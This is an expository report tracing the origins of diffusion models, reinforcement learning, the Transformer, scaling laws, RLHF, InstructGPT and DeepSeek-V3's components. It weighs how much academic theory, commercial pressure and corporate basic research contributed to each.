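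Small steps matter because many different photographs could have produced the same very noisy image, so nobody could recover the original in one step. But if each step adds only a little Gaussian noise (noise that follows the bell curve), the reverse of that step is also approximately Gaussian. The network then only has to estimate the centre of a bell curve, and sometimes its width, instead of a complicated distribution over all possible pictures. The mathematician William Feller had studied such processes in 1949.

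### Where diffusion models came from

Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues used Feller's result in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). Three of the four researchers worked at Stanford and one at the University of California, Berkeley. They took the idea from the physics of systems that change over time, such as a drop of ink spreading through water. A physical process can destroy the structure in a distribution in steps small enough to reverse, and they proposed training a network to reverse them. They also derived a training objective, a lower bound on how probable the model makes the real data. The US Office of Naval Research, several charitable foundations and Khan Academy, an educational non-profit, funded the work.

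For diffusion models, theory clearly came first. The procedure, the form of the reverse steps and the quantity to optimise all came from physics, before anyone had generated an impressive picture this way. But the theory did not make the method popular. For the next five years, most researchers who generated images preferred generative adversarial networks, which produced sharper pictures at the time. Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced these networks at the University of Montreal in 2014.

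Ho, Jain and Abbeel, all at Berkeley, made diffusion competitive in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). They trained the network to predict the noise, as described above, and simplified the objective by dropping the different weights that the theory assigned to the error at each step. On a standard set of small photographs, this improved the score for image quality from 13.51 to 3.17. The score measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. A model trained with the original weights assigned slightly higher probability to real data but produced worse pictures. The largest practical gain therefore came from departing from the theory, although the objective they simplified was derived from it.

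A separate line of theory led to nearly the same method. In 2005, Aapo Hyvärinen at the University of Helsinki showed how to estimate the direction in which data become more probable without calculating the probabilities themselves. Song and Ermon at Stanford built an image generator on this idea in 2019, and Ho's team showed that their own training objective was closely related to it. Without the Berkeley paper, another university group that had also started from theory would probably have developed diffusion within a year or so.

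Companies provided much of the scale. The Berkeley team had public funding but used specialised AI chips that Google lent to researchers. In 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol at OpenAI enlarged and tuned the networks until they beat adversarial networks on ImageNet pictures. They found their improvements mainly by comparing designs in experiments.

The next large saving came from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2022), by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and Heidelberg University, with one co-author at the company Runway. One network compresses each picture, diffusion takes place on the compressed version, and another network turns the result back into pixels. A 512-by-512-pixel colour picture contains 786,432 numbers. The compressed version typically contains 16,384, so the diffusion network handles 48 times fewer. German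 public funds supported the research.

Stable Diffusion, the well-known model based on this method, also needed a company's computing power. Stability AI, a London start-up, supplied about 150,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's A100 chips, which its chief executive valued at around $600,000. An academic with four such chips would have needed more than four years for the same work. The training pictures came from LAION, a German non-profit, and the part of the model that interprets written descriptions came from OpenAI, which had released its weights. The university group that had the central idea could not easily have produced the model on its own.

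Diffusion is also less important to frontier models than its fame suggests. Most language models produce text one piece at a time, without diffusion. OpenAI's first DALL-E generated pictures in a similar way in 2021, and the company returned to that approach for GPT-4o's image generator in 2025. Without diffusion, image generators would still have existed, but they would probably have been worse or more expensive for several years.

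### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, without anyone showing it the right action. Two basic methods are temporal-difference learning, which estimates how good a situation is, and policy gradients, which change how likely the program is to take each action.

Suppose a program playing a board game estimates its chance of winning at 60%, and after the next move estimates it at 40%. Temporal-difference learning treats the later estimate as better informed. It moves the earlier one part of the way towards it, say to 58%, without waiting for the game to end. In symbols:

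V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimated value of the current position, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next one, and r is any reward received in between. γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. In the example, r is 0, γ is 1 and α is 0.1.

Arthur Samuel at IBM had used a version of temporal-difference learning in a draughts program by 1959. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed the idea at the University of Massachusetts in the early 1980s, with US Air Force funding and ideas from research on how animals learn. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988), Sutton presented the general method and proved that, under certain conditions, its estimates approach the right values on average. In this case, a company had a working program before university researchers developed the theory.

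Policy gradients depend more directly on mathematics. Ronald Williams, who had also worked on the 1986 backpropagation paper, published a family of methods called REINFORCE in 1992. Applied to a language model, the method works roughly as follows. The model writes ten answers to a question, and a checker gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the others. If three are correct, the average reward is 0.3. Each correct answer is then 0.7 above average and each wrong answer 0.3 below it. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those differences. In symbols, the update follows

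(R − b) × ∇ log π(answer)

where R is the reward, b the average, and π(answer) the probability that the model gives that answer. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change in the weights that raises the quantity after it fastest. Williams proved that such updates increase the expected reward on average. The proof does not require any knowledge of how the reward is calculated, so it covers a person's opinion or the result of running a piece of code as well as points in a game.

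Sutton, McAllester and colleagues extended this in 1999 with the policy-gradient theorem, which showed when an estimate of value could replace the actual reward. Schulman and colleagues then limited how far each update could change the program's behaviour, with trust region policy optimization (TRPO) in 2015 and a simpler version, proximal policy optimization (PPO), in 2017. Developers later used PPO to train language models on human feedback. Not all of these researchers worked at universities when they published.

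| Method | Researchers | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference learning, 1988 | Sutton | GTE Laboratories, part of a telephone company |
| REINFORCE, 1992 | Williams | Northeastern University |
| Policy-gradient theorem, 1999 | Sutton, McAllester and colleagues | AT&T Labs |
| TRPO, 2015 | Schulman and colleagues | University of California, Berkeley |
| PPO, 2017 | Schulman and colleagues | OpenAI, then a non-profit |

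The Atlantic Council's claim that reinforcement learning came out of federally funded academic laboratories is therefore only partly right. It fits Barto and Sutton's early work and Williams's paper, but two of the main theoretical papers came from telephone companies. Both were probably corporate basic research. Sutton's examples in 1988 included weather forecasting and a random walk, neither of which would have helped GTE's telephone business. Theory-led work could be done outside a university, but it needed an employer that could wait for commercial results.

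In 2015, researchers at Facebook used REINFORCE to train text generators, 23 years after Williams's paper. OpenAI applied policy gradients to its language model GPT-2 in 2019, using human judgements as the reward, and ChatGPT followed in 2022. Even the shortest of these gaps is much longer than the eight to fifteen years that Utterback found for other innovations. The mathematics was ready, but the method can only reinforce good answers that a model already produces sometimes. A model that writes near-random text almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Large pre-trained models, mostly from companies, removed that obstacle.

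Some of the theory has proved less useful than the rest. PPO usually trains a second network to estimate values, using temporal differences. The method DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model drops that network and compares each answer with the average for its group, much as in the example above. Some of the newest training methods are therefore closer to Williams's 1992 work than to later theory.

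### Did theory lead or follow?

Critics of the theory-led account argue that theorists mostly explained deep learning after it already worked. The best-known evidence is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017). They took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and replaced the labels with random ones, so that a picture of a dog might be labeled "truck". Standard networks still learned to reproduce every label in the training data. The networks did no better than chance on new pictures, because the random labels had no pattern to learn.

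This was a problem for the standard theory of generalisation, which explains why a program that does well on its training data should also do well on new data. The theory puts an upper limit on the gap between the program's error on training data and its error on new data, based on how flexible the program is. One measure of flexibility, Rademacher complexity, is essentially how well the program can fit random labels. If it can fit them perfectly, the measure takes its highest value, and the theory guarantees only that the error on new data will be no more than about 100%. Yet the same networks did well on new pictures when trained with the true labels. They still generalised fairly well when Zhang's team switched off the usual techniques against overfitting. The theory could not explain the success of the most important method in the field, though it had not been proved false.

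In the 2000s, theory even led many researchers to leave neural networks for support vector machines, which have a more elegant mathematical justification and came largely out of work at Bell Labs. Support vector machines won the ImageNet competition in 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet then beat comparable methods by a wide margin. In a later preface to the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and his co-authors recall that around that time a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that its use of neural networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Progress would have come later if everyone had insisted on understanding first, as the reviewers did.

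Researchers can also be wrong about why their own methods work. In 2015, Ioffe and Szegedy at Google introduced batch normalization, which speeds up training by rescaling the signals inside a network. They argued that it worked by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. The method had been useful for years before anyone seriously tested that explanation. In 2018, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology deliberately made those distributions unstable again, and the networks still trained well.

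The best reply is that theory supplied the tools, even if it did not predict how well they would work. Backpropagation depends on calculus, and stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, goes back to a 1951 mathematics paper by Robbins and Monro. Policy gradients and the diffusion objective both came from mathematical derivations. Researchers would have been unlikely to find any of these by trial and error alone, because there are too many ways to change millions of weights. The random-label experiment does not affect this argument, since it concerns why trained networks generalise, not how to train them.

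However, the reply supports a weaker claim than the one in dispute. Calculus has been available to everyone for centuries, so it cannot explain why AI improved in the 2010s or why one group succeeded before others. Diffusion and policy gradients are better evidence that theory led to breakthroughs, because somebody derived a specific new method. AlexNet is much weaker evidence, because its builders chose among known techniques by testing them.

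This disagreement does not divide companies from universities either. Four of the five researchers on the random-label paper did the work at Google's AI laboratories, and the fifth worked at DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned. Later in 2017, Ali Rahimi, another Google researcher, compared machine learning to alchemy in a conference speech and called for more rigour. LeCun, who by then worked for both Facebook and New York University, replied that engineering usually comes before theory, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. Thermodynamics, however, later helped researchers to invent diffusion models.

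Theory has occasionally made a useful prediction about large models. Yang, Hu and colleagues worked out mathematically how the learning rate in each layer should change as a network gets wider, so that the best settings for a small network would also suit a large one. In 2022, they reported tuning a model with 40 million weights and transferring the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The search used only 7% as much compute as training the large model once. Five authors worked at Microsoft and the other five at OpenAI.

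## Which breakthroughs came from companies, and did commercial pressure lead to them?

Companies did most of the work that turned neural networks into chatbots. Google introduced the Transformer in 2017, OpenAI built the GPT models, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method of training on human judgements that later taught those models to follow instructions. There is much less evidence that competition for customers produced these advances. The link to commercial pressure is clear for machine translation and for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, but weak for most of the work in between.

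### Translation and the attention mechanism

Today's language models grew out of research on translation. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014), a paper from Google, used two recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and carry forward a memory of earlier words. The first compressed an English sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the second turned the list into French. The system scored 34.8 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches the wording of human translations. A conventional phrase-by-phrase system scored 33.3.

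In the same month, *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) suggested that the fixed-length list was a bottleneck, because a fifty-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one. The paper's network kept a separate list of numbers for each English word. Before writing each French word, it scored every English word for relevance, converted the scores into weights that add up to one, and used them to average the lists, a method the paper called attention.

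For networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5. That was well below the phrase-based system's 33.3, although the network with attention scored slightly higher on sentences without rare words. The work took place at the University of Montreal, mostly with Canadian public funding, and was not tied to a product. It began with a diagnosis of why existing networks failed, though not a mathematical theory of the failure.

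Google was using attention in a product within two years. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a production system with an attention component similar to Montreal's. In a test on simple, isolated sentences, people found 60% fewer errors in its translations than in those of Google's phrase-based system. Neural translation had been too slow for a public service, so the team sped it up with less precise arithmetic and Google's own AI chips. They also used reinforcement learning to raise the BLEU score directly, but human ratings did not improve.

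### How the Transformer works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which uses attention without a recurrent network. A recurrent network must finish the tenth word of a sentence before it starts on the eleventh, which wastes hardware designed to do many calculations at once. The Transformer compares all the words in a passage of training text in parallel.

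For each word in the sentence "The cat drank the milk because it was thirsty," the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The query represents the information the word needs, the key represents the kind of information it has, and the value is the information itself. To interpret "it", the network multiplies the query for "it" by each word's key, number by number, and adds up the results to get a score for that word.

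Suppose the scores are 2 for "cat", 1 for "milk" and 0 for "drank", and ignore the other words. A function called softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The network then averages the three values in those proportions, so its new representation of "it" draws mostly on "cat". In symbols:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

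Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values for all the words, and d is the length of each query. Longer queries tend to produce larger scores, and very large scores put nearly all the weight on one word, which slows learning. Dividing by √d prevents this. Vaswani's team gave a short statistical argument that longer queries produce larger scores, but only suspected that this was why scaling helped. Each layer of the original Transformer does the whole calculation eight times with different learned weights, so it can track several kinds of relationship at once. Because averaging ignores word order, the network also adds numbers to each word's representation to encode its position.

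The larger version of the Transformer scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, about two points above the best earlier result. It scored 41.8 on English-to-French, although one passage of the paper gives 41.0. It trained in three and a half days on eight Nvidia GPUs. A smaller version trained in 12 hours and beat the best earlier English-to-German system, which combined several networks, with about one twenty-third of the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the Transformer's advantage over recurrent networks grows with scale.

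### Why the Transformer came from Google

A typical academic with four comparable GPUs could have trained the smaller Transformer model in about a day, so computing power does not explain why Google developed the Transformer first. The experiments behind it were probably harder to match. "Attention Is All You Need" credits one team member with testing "countless model variants", and all eight authors did the work at Google, including Aidan Gomez of the University of Toronto.

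The Transformer was closely connected to Google's translation service. Łukasz Kaiser worked on both, and the French experiments used the production system's method of splitting up words. However, Vaswani and colleagues justified the design by its faster parallel training and shorter paths between distant words, and did not mention customers or prices. Google also published the method and the code, which suggests that it was not trying to beat rival translation services, although publishing did help it recruit researchers.

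Other groups were close to inventing the Transformer. Facebook had published a fast translation system based on convolutional networks a month earlier, and several groups had already used attention to relate words within a single sentence. Without Google, somebody would probably have combined these ideas within a couple of years. The nearest competitors included company laboratories, so the Transformer is stronger evidence for industry than AlexNet is for any single university. However, much of this rivalry was over research results.

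### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI was still a non-profit when it released GPT-1 in June 2018. The model used 12 layers of the Transformer's decoder, the half that generates the output. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in a large body of text, then trained it further on each task. Google's BERT followed a few months later. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes a "gold rush" towards larger models after BERT's success.

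*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) traces the growth of language models from about 100 million weights in GPT-1 to 1.5 billion in GPT-2 and 17 billion in a Microsoft model of early 2020. GPT-3, which the paper introduced, had 175 billion. The developers were mostly competing on size and benchmark scores rather than commercially. BERT was the main exception, because Google began using it in its search engine in 2019. OpenAI had no comparable product when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and it withheld the full model for nine months because of concerns about misuse.

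GPT-3 needed no further training for each new task. A user could put a few examples in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and the model would continue the pattern. On a set of trivia questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several. The second score was a record among models that could not look anything up, including those trained specifically for the task. GPT-3 still did badly on some tests of reading and logical inference.

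Few people expected scale to improve language models so much. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which reports a discussion among researchers, notes that GPT-3 worked much like GPT-2 but was trained on 570 gigabytes of text instead of 40. Participants found it remarkable that the new abilities came just from a larger model and more data.

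Brown's team wanted a "broadly useful" model that would not need thousands of labelled examples for every task. That aim has obvious commercial value, but they presented it mainly as a scientific problem, noting that people can learn a new language task from a brief instruction.

*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) attributes companies' early dominance of LLM research to computing power, proprietary data and investment. Proprietary data is the least convincing explanation for the early GPT models. OpenAI built GPT-2's dataset from public web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a university could have collected the same pages.

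### Scaling laws

OpenAI had some reason to expect that a much larger model would work. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many small models and measured their loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. A token is a word or part of a word. When they split the compute well between a bigger model and more training, the loss followed a power law:

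L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, and C is the compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a chip performs in a day at a sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second.

The formula gives a loss of 2.11 with 100 petaflop/s-days of compute and 1.88 with 1,000, about 11% less. That raises the typical (geometric average) probability the model assigns to the correct next token from 12% to 15%. Every further tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same 11%, so halving it would take about a million times as much compute. Returns diminish quickly but predictably, so a laboratory could estimate what a larger run would achieve before paying for it.

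The prediction came from fitting curves to experiments. Kaplan and colleagues hoped someone would find a theory from which to derive the laws, and compared their results to the gas laws, which physicists knew before they could explain them in terms of molecules. More than six years later, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still treats scaling laws as local empirical models. Scaling laws therefore only partly support the theory-led account, because researchers had good grounds for expecting success but did not understand why it would happen.

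The formula also had limits. Language is partly unpredictable, so the loss cannot fall forever. Kaplan's team calculated that their laws would contradict one another at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of training compute, give or take a factor of ten, a range that includes the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

Universities and other companies contributed here too. Kaplan was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University as well as a researcher at OpenAI, and a team at the Chinese company Baidu had found similar power laws in 2017. OpenAI stood out mainly for how much it was willing to spend based on the trend.

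### How Chinchilla corrected the balance

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A laboratory with a fixed compute budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan's results implied that a laboratory with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text.

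In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to test how to divide compute between model size and training data. They found that the numbers of weights and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as many of each. To check this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher.

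| Model | Weights (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

Chinchilla beat all three larger models on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

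Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the earlier mistake to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually so that it is small by the end of a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model and took some results partway through, while the steps were still large. A run whose schedule ended at that point would have done better. This made training on less text look less effective than it was, which distorted the estimate of how model size should grow.

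Hoffmann's team used three methods to reach their conclusion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed their data and disputed their reported confidence intervals, but the Chinchilla model's success does not depend on those intervals.

Chinchilla was also cheaper to run than Gopher. A model performs about two operations per weight for each token it processes, so Chinchilla, with a quarter as many weights, needed roughly a quarter of the compute to answer the same question. That saving would matter a great deal to a company selling answers, but DeepMind was not selling a chatbot at the time. Hoffmann and colleagues mention the saving as a further benefit, but their main question was how to get the best model from a fixed training budget.

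### Learning from human feedback

A model that predicts text well is not necessarily helpful. The method for making it more helpful came from research on robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train programs to do things that people can recognise but not easily define in a formula, such as a good backflip by a simulated robot (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017).

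They showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score that predicted these choices. If clip A scores *r*ₐ and clip B scores *r*ᵦ, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

e^*r*ₐ / (e^*r*ₐ + e^*r*ᵦ)

If one attempt scores a point higher than another, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer it, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Reinforcement learning then trained the robot to earn high scores from the reward model. The backflip took about an hour of human time, because the reward model could judge the vast majority of attempts without a person's help.

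Christiano and his co-authors worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, but their formula came from a 1952 statistics paper and their basic approach from academic work on learning from preferences. They credit, in particular, earlier papers by Akrour's group in France and Wilson's group at Oregon State University, and describe their own contribution as making the approach work with deep networks on harder tasks. They mention no product, and say they were motivated partly by safety, because a program that pursues a badly written goal may do something its designers never wanted.

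### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used human feedback to train GPT-3. OpenAI had begun selling access to GPT-3 through an API, which lets other companies' software send prompts to the model. Many of the prompts in the study came from those customers.

OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps, with the help of about 40 contractors. First, the contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and the PPO algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to raise the scores.

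Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Fine-tuning the large version took about 65 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

This does not mean that the small model knew more or reasoned better, since GPT-3 often continued a prompt instead of obeying it. Asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced more story requests, while InstructGPT started the story. The raters also followed OpenAI's instructions, and the prompts came from its customers, so the test measured helpfulness to a particular group. The new training lowered scores on some academic benchmarks, although mixing in some of the original pre-training recovered most of the loss.

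The customers' prompts are the best evidence in this period that a market improved the research. Academic datasets concentrated on tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification and short-answer questions. These made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Raters preferred InstructGPT 78% and 79% of the time when comparing it with two versions of GPT-3, each trained on a large collection of academic tasks. A university group without customers could have used the same algorithm but would have had trouble learning which tasks to train the model for.

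Even so, InstructGPT came from OpenAI's alignment team, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Ouyang's team described it as a step in a longer safety programme, and also valued feedback from real customers on whether its techniques worked. Making the model safer and making it more useful required much the same research, so the safety and commercial motives are hard to separate.

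### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It was a newer GPT model trained in much the same way as InstructGPT, with added examples of conversation. The main novelty was that anyone could use it, and more than a million people signed up within five days.

Google already had a similar system, a conversational model called LaMDA. It announced the model in May 2021 and published a detailed paper, *LaMDA* (2022), ten months before ChatGPT appeared. According to *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), LaMDA was trained on 1.56 trillion words, and people labelled its answers for whether they were sensible, specific, interesting and safe. It could also consult outside sources. Yet Google let the public try only limited demonstrations. After ChatGPT's success, CNBC reported that Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, had told staff that the company had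 to be more cautious than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose.

Google's caution about releasing a chatbot counts against the simple claim that commercial pressure leads to breakthroughs. The company had the research, the computers and the users, but its existing business gave it a reason to wait. A chatbot that invented facts could damage trust in Google Search, and one that worked well might reduce the number of searches Google could sell ads on.

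Rivalry may have affected when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that some of the company's executives had worried that competitors would release chatbots first. If so, competition sped up the public release of a method that was already finished. Google and Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, were also developing similar assistants, so a comparable product would probably have appeared within a year or so anyway.

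### What money was at stake

OpenAI became more commercial during these years. In March 2019 it set up a company that could accept investment but capped investors' returns, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computers and staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI said then that selling a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus, so it planned to license its technology instead. In June 2020 it launched its API and said that commercial products would help pay for its research.

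| Work | Developer | Product, rival or revenue at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, 2014 | University of Montreal | None |
| Neural translation system, 2016 | Google | An existing translation service |
| Transformer, 2017 | Google | The same service, and rival researchers at Facebook |
| Learning from human preferences, 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | None |
| GPT-1 and GPT-2, 2018–19 | OpenAI, then a non-profit | No product, but BERT was a research rival |
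| Scaling laws and GPT-3, 2020 | OpenAI, after Microsoft's investment | API launched two weeks after the GPT-3 paper |
| InstructGPT, early 2022 | OpenAI | Paying API customers |
| Chinchilla, March 2022 | DeepMind | No language product of its own |

The case that commercial pressure led to breakthroughs is strongest from 2020 onwards. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a computing cluster provided by Microsoft, which expected to sell products based on the results. In June 2022 Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub began charging $10 a month for Copilot, a programming assistant that ran on a descendant of GPT-3. OpenAI needed to show that its models could earn money if it wanted more investment.

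But OpenAI's revenue was still small. Fortune, citing company documents, reported that OpenAI expected revenue of less than $30 million in 2022 and a loss of more than $500 million. If it had mainly wanted to please its current customers, it would not have spent so much more than they paid. It was betting on customers who did not yet exist, much as Nvidia had done with CUDA.

Mowery and Rosenberg's test is whether demand changed and research changed in response. InstructGPT passes because customers' prompts showed that GPT-3 was answering the wrong kind of question, and the researchers retrained it. Google's translation system is a less clear case, because people had wanted better translations for decades and it was the technology that changed in 2014. GPT-1, GPT-2 and the scaling laws fail because no identifiable customer or price prompted them.

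### Corporate basic research

Corporate basic research accounts for more of this period's breakthroughs than university theory or competition for customers. Google could afford to let researchers follow promising ideas because it earned about $95 billion from advertising in 2017, the year it introduced the Transformer. DeepMind is an even clearer case, since it lost £477 million in 2019 and its parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. Supporting a laboratory on those terms would have been too expensive for most universities and unattractive to most companies under pressure from rivals.

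In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) compared companies by publications, citations, training runs and how widely others adopted their methods, and found that Google, OpenAI and Meta had played a substantial role. Google and Meta had very large advertising profits. Tencent and Baidu were also big and profitable but had less impact on many of the same measures, so money from an existing business was not enough. Which researchers a company chose and how much freedom they had probably mattered too.

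OpenAI fits this account less well because it had no profits. Donors paid for its early work, and from 2019 it relied on Microsoft, which could afford to invest $1 billion because its annual profit was about $39 billion. The hope of future sales helped attract that money, but OpenAI's researchers had a lot of freedom in how to spend it.

If these laboratories had kept their funding but never needed paying customers, the Transformer, the scaling laws and Chinchilla would probably have appeared at about the same time. So would GPT-3, if someone without commercial hopes had paid for the computers. InstructGPT would have had to rely more on prompts that contractors wrote, and might have been less useful as a result. ChatGPT's timing is the most doubtful, since OpenAI could have kept it in the laboratory as long as Google kept LaMDA.

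## Where did the methods in current models come from, and how much did each add?

Companies published most of the methods in the best-documented recent language models, often with university co-authors. Several standard parts of these models came from universities alone. Some methods improved the models far more than others. According to the most detailed estimate available, two methods from company laboratories account for most of the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, although the one with the larger effect built on university work.

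### Epoch AI's count of innovations

Cottier and colleagues compared companies' publications and training runs, and also counted how often large language models used each company's ideas. They took a list of innovations from a 2023 survey of language models and traced each one to the paper that introduced it. Then they read the papers on ten models to see which innovations each had adopted. These were the largest publicly documented language models by training compute as of June 2023, and included Google's PaLM, DeepMind's Chinchilla, Meta's LLaMA and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

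The final list had 26 innovations. Google, not counting DeepMind, introduced 14 of them, which account for 55 adoptions across the ten models. OpenAI introduced five, with 19 adoptions, and Meta three, with 13. Each company's innovations appeared in about four of the ten models on average, so Google's lead in total adoptions came from introducing more innovations.

Google's total also depends on how finely one divides ideas. The Transformer paper supplies three of the 26 entries (the general architecture, its encoder-decoder form and its way of encoding position), and a Google paper from 2018 supplies two more. Layer normalization also counts for Google, although two of its three authors worked only at the University of Toronto and the third, Hinton, worked at both Toronto and Google. OpenAI ranks second but would fall behind Meta without one debatable entry, the use of examples in a prompt.

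The count compares companies only with one another, so it can't show whether companies or universities contributed more. It covers only innovations with at least one company author, which excludes the Adam optimiser. It also leaves out weight decay, a standard way to keep weights small, because the idea goes back at least to a 1943 mathematics paper. Excluding methods with long or unclear histories will tend to exclude academic ones. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are missing because their developers published too little about them. Cottier and colleagues call their choice of innovations, origins and models somewhat arbitrary.

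### The parts of DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of that year's leading models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the design in unusual detail, enough to trace where its parts came from, including those that universities developed without a company. For each of thirteen parts, the table gives the paper that introduced it in roughly its present form.

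| Part | First paper | Authors' employers | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into tokens) | Sennrich and colleagues, 2015 | University of Edinburgh | Translate rare words |
| Transformer | Vaswani and colleagues, 2017 | Google | Faster parallel training |
| Sparse mixture of experts | Shazeer and colleagues, 2017 | Google, Jagiellonian University | More weights for the same compute |
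| Mixed-precision training | Micikevicius and colleagues, 2017 | Nvidia, Baidu | Faster training, less memory |
| AdamW optimiser | Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017 | University of Freiburg | Better results on new data |
| RMSNorm (normalisation) | Zhang and Sennrich, 2019 | Universities of Edinburgh and Zurich | Less computation |
| ZeRO (divides training data structures among chips) | Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2019 | Microsoft | Fit larger models in memory |
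| SwiGLU (activation function) | Shazeer, 2020 | Google | Lower loss |
| Rotary position encoding | Su and colleagues, 2021 | Zhuiyi Technology | Represent the distance between words |
| YaRN (extends the length of text a model can handle) | Peng and colleagues, 2023 | Nous Research, EleutherAI, University of Geneva | Longer texts with little extra training |
| DeepSeekMoE | Dai and colleagues, 2024 | DeepSeek with Peking, Tsinghua and Nanjing universities | More specialised experts, cheaper training |
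| Multi-token prediction | Gloeckle and colleagues, 2024 | Meta, École des Ponts, Paris-Saclay University | Better and faster models |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek, 2024 | DeepSeek | Cheaper answers |

Companies alone published six of the thirteen, universities alone three, and mixed teams four. Counting the earlier work these methods built on would favour universities. Researchers at MIT and the University of Toronto proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, and the Transformer relies on the attention mechanism from Montreal. Byte-pair encoding came from neither group. Philip Gage, a programmer, published it in 1994 as a way to compress files.

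Mixture of experts explains much of how DeepSeek-V3 could be large and fairly cheap to train. Most of its layers contain 257 small sub-networks, called experts. One expert processes every token, and a router picks eight of the other 256 for each token based on its content. The model has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion, about 5.5%, for any one token.

A router can easily send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the chips that hold the other experts idle. Earlier developers discouraged this by adding a penalty to the training error, but a large penalty made the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a number to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After each training step, it lowers the number if the expert received too many tokens and raises it if the expert received too few.

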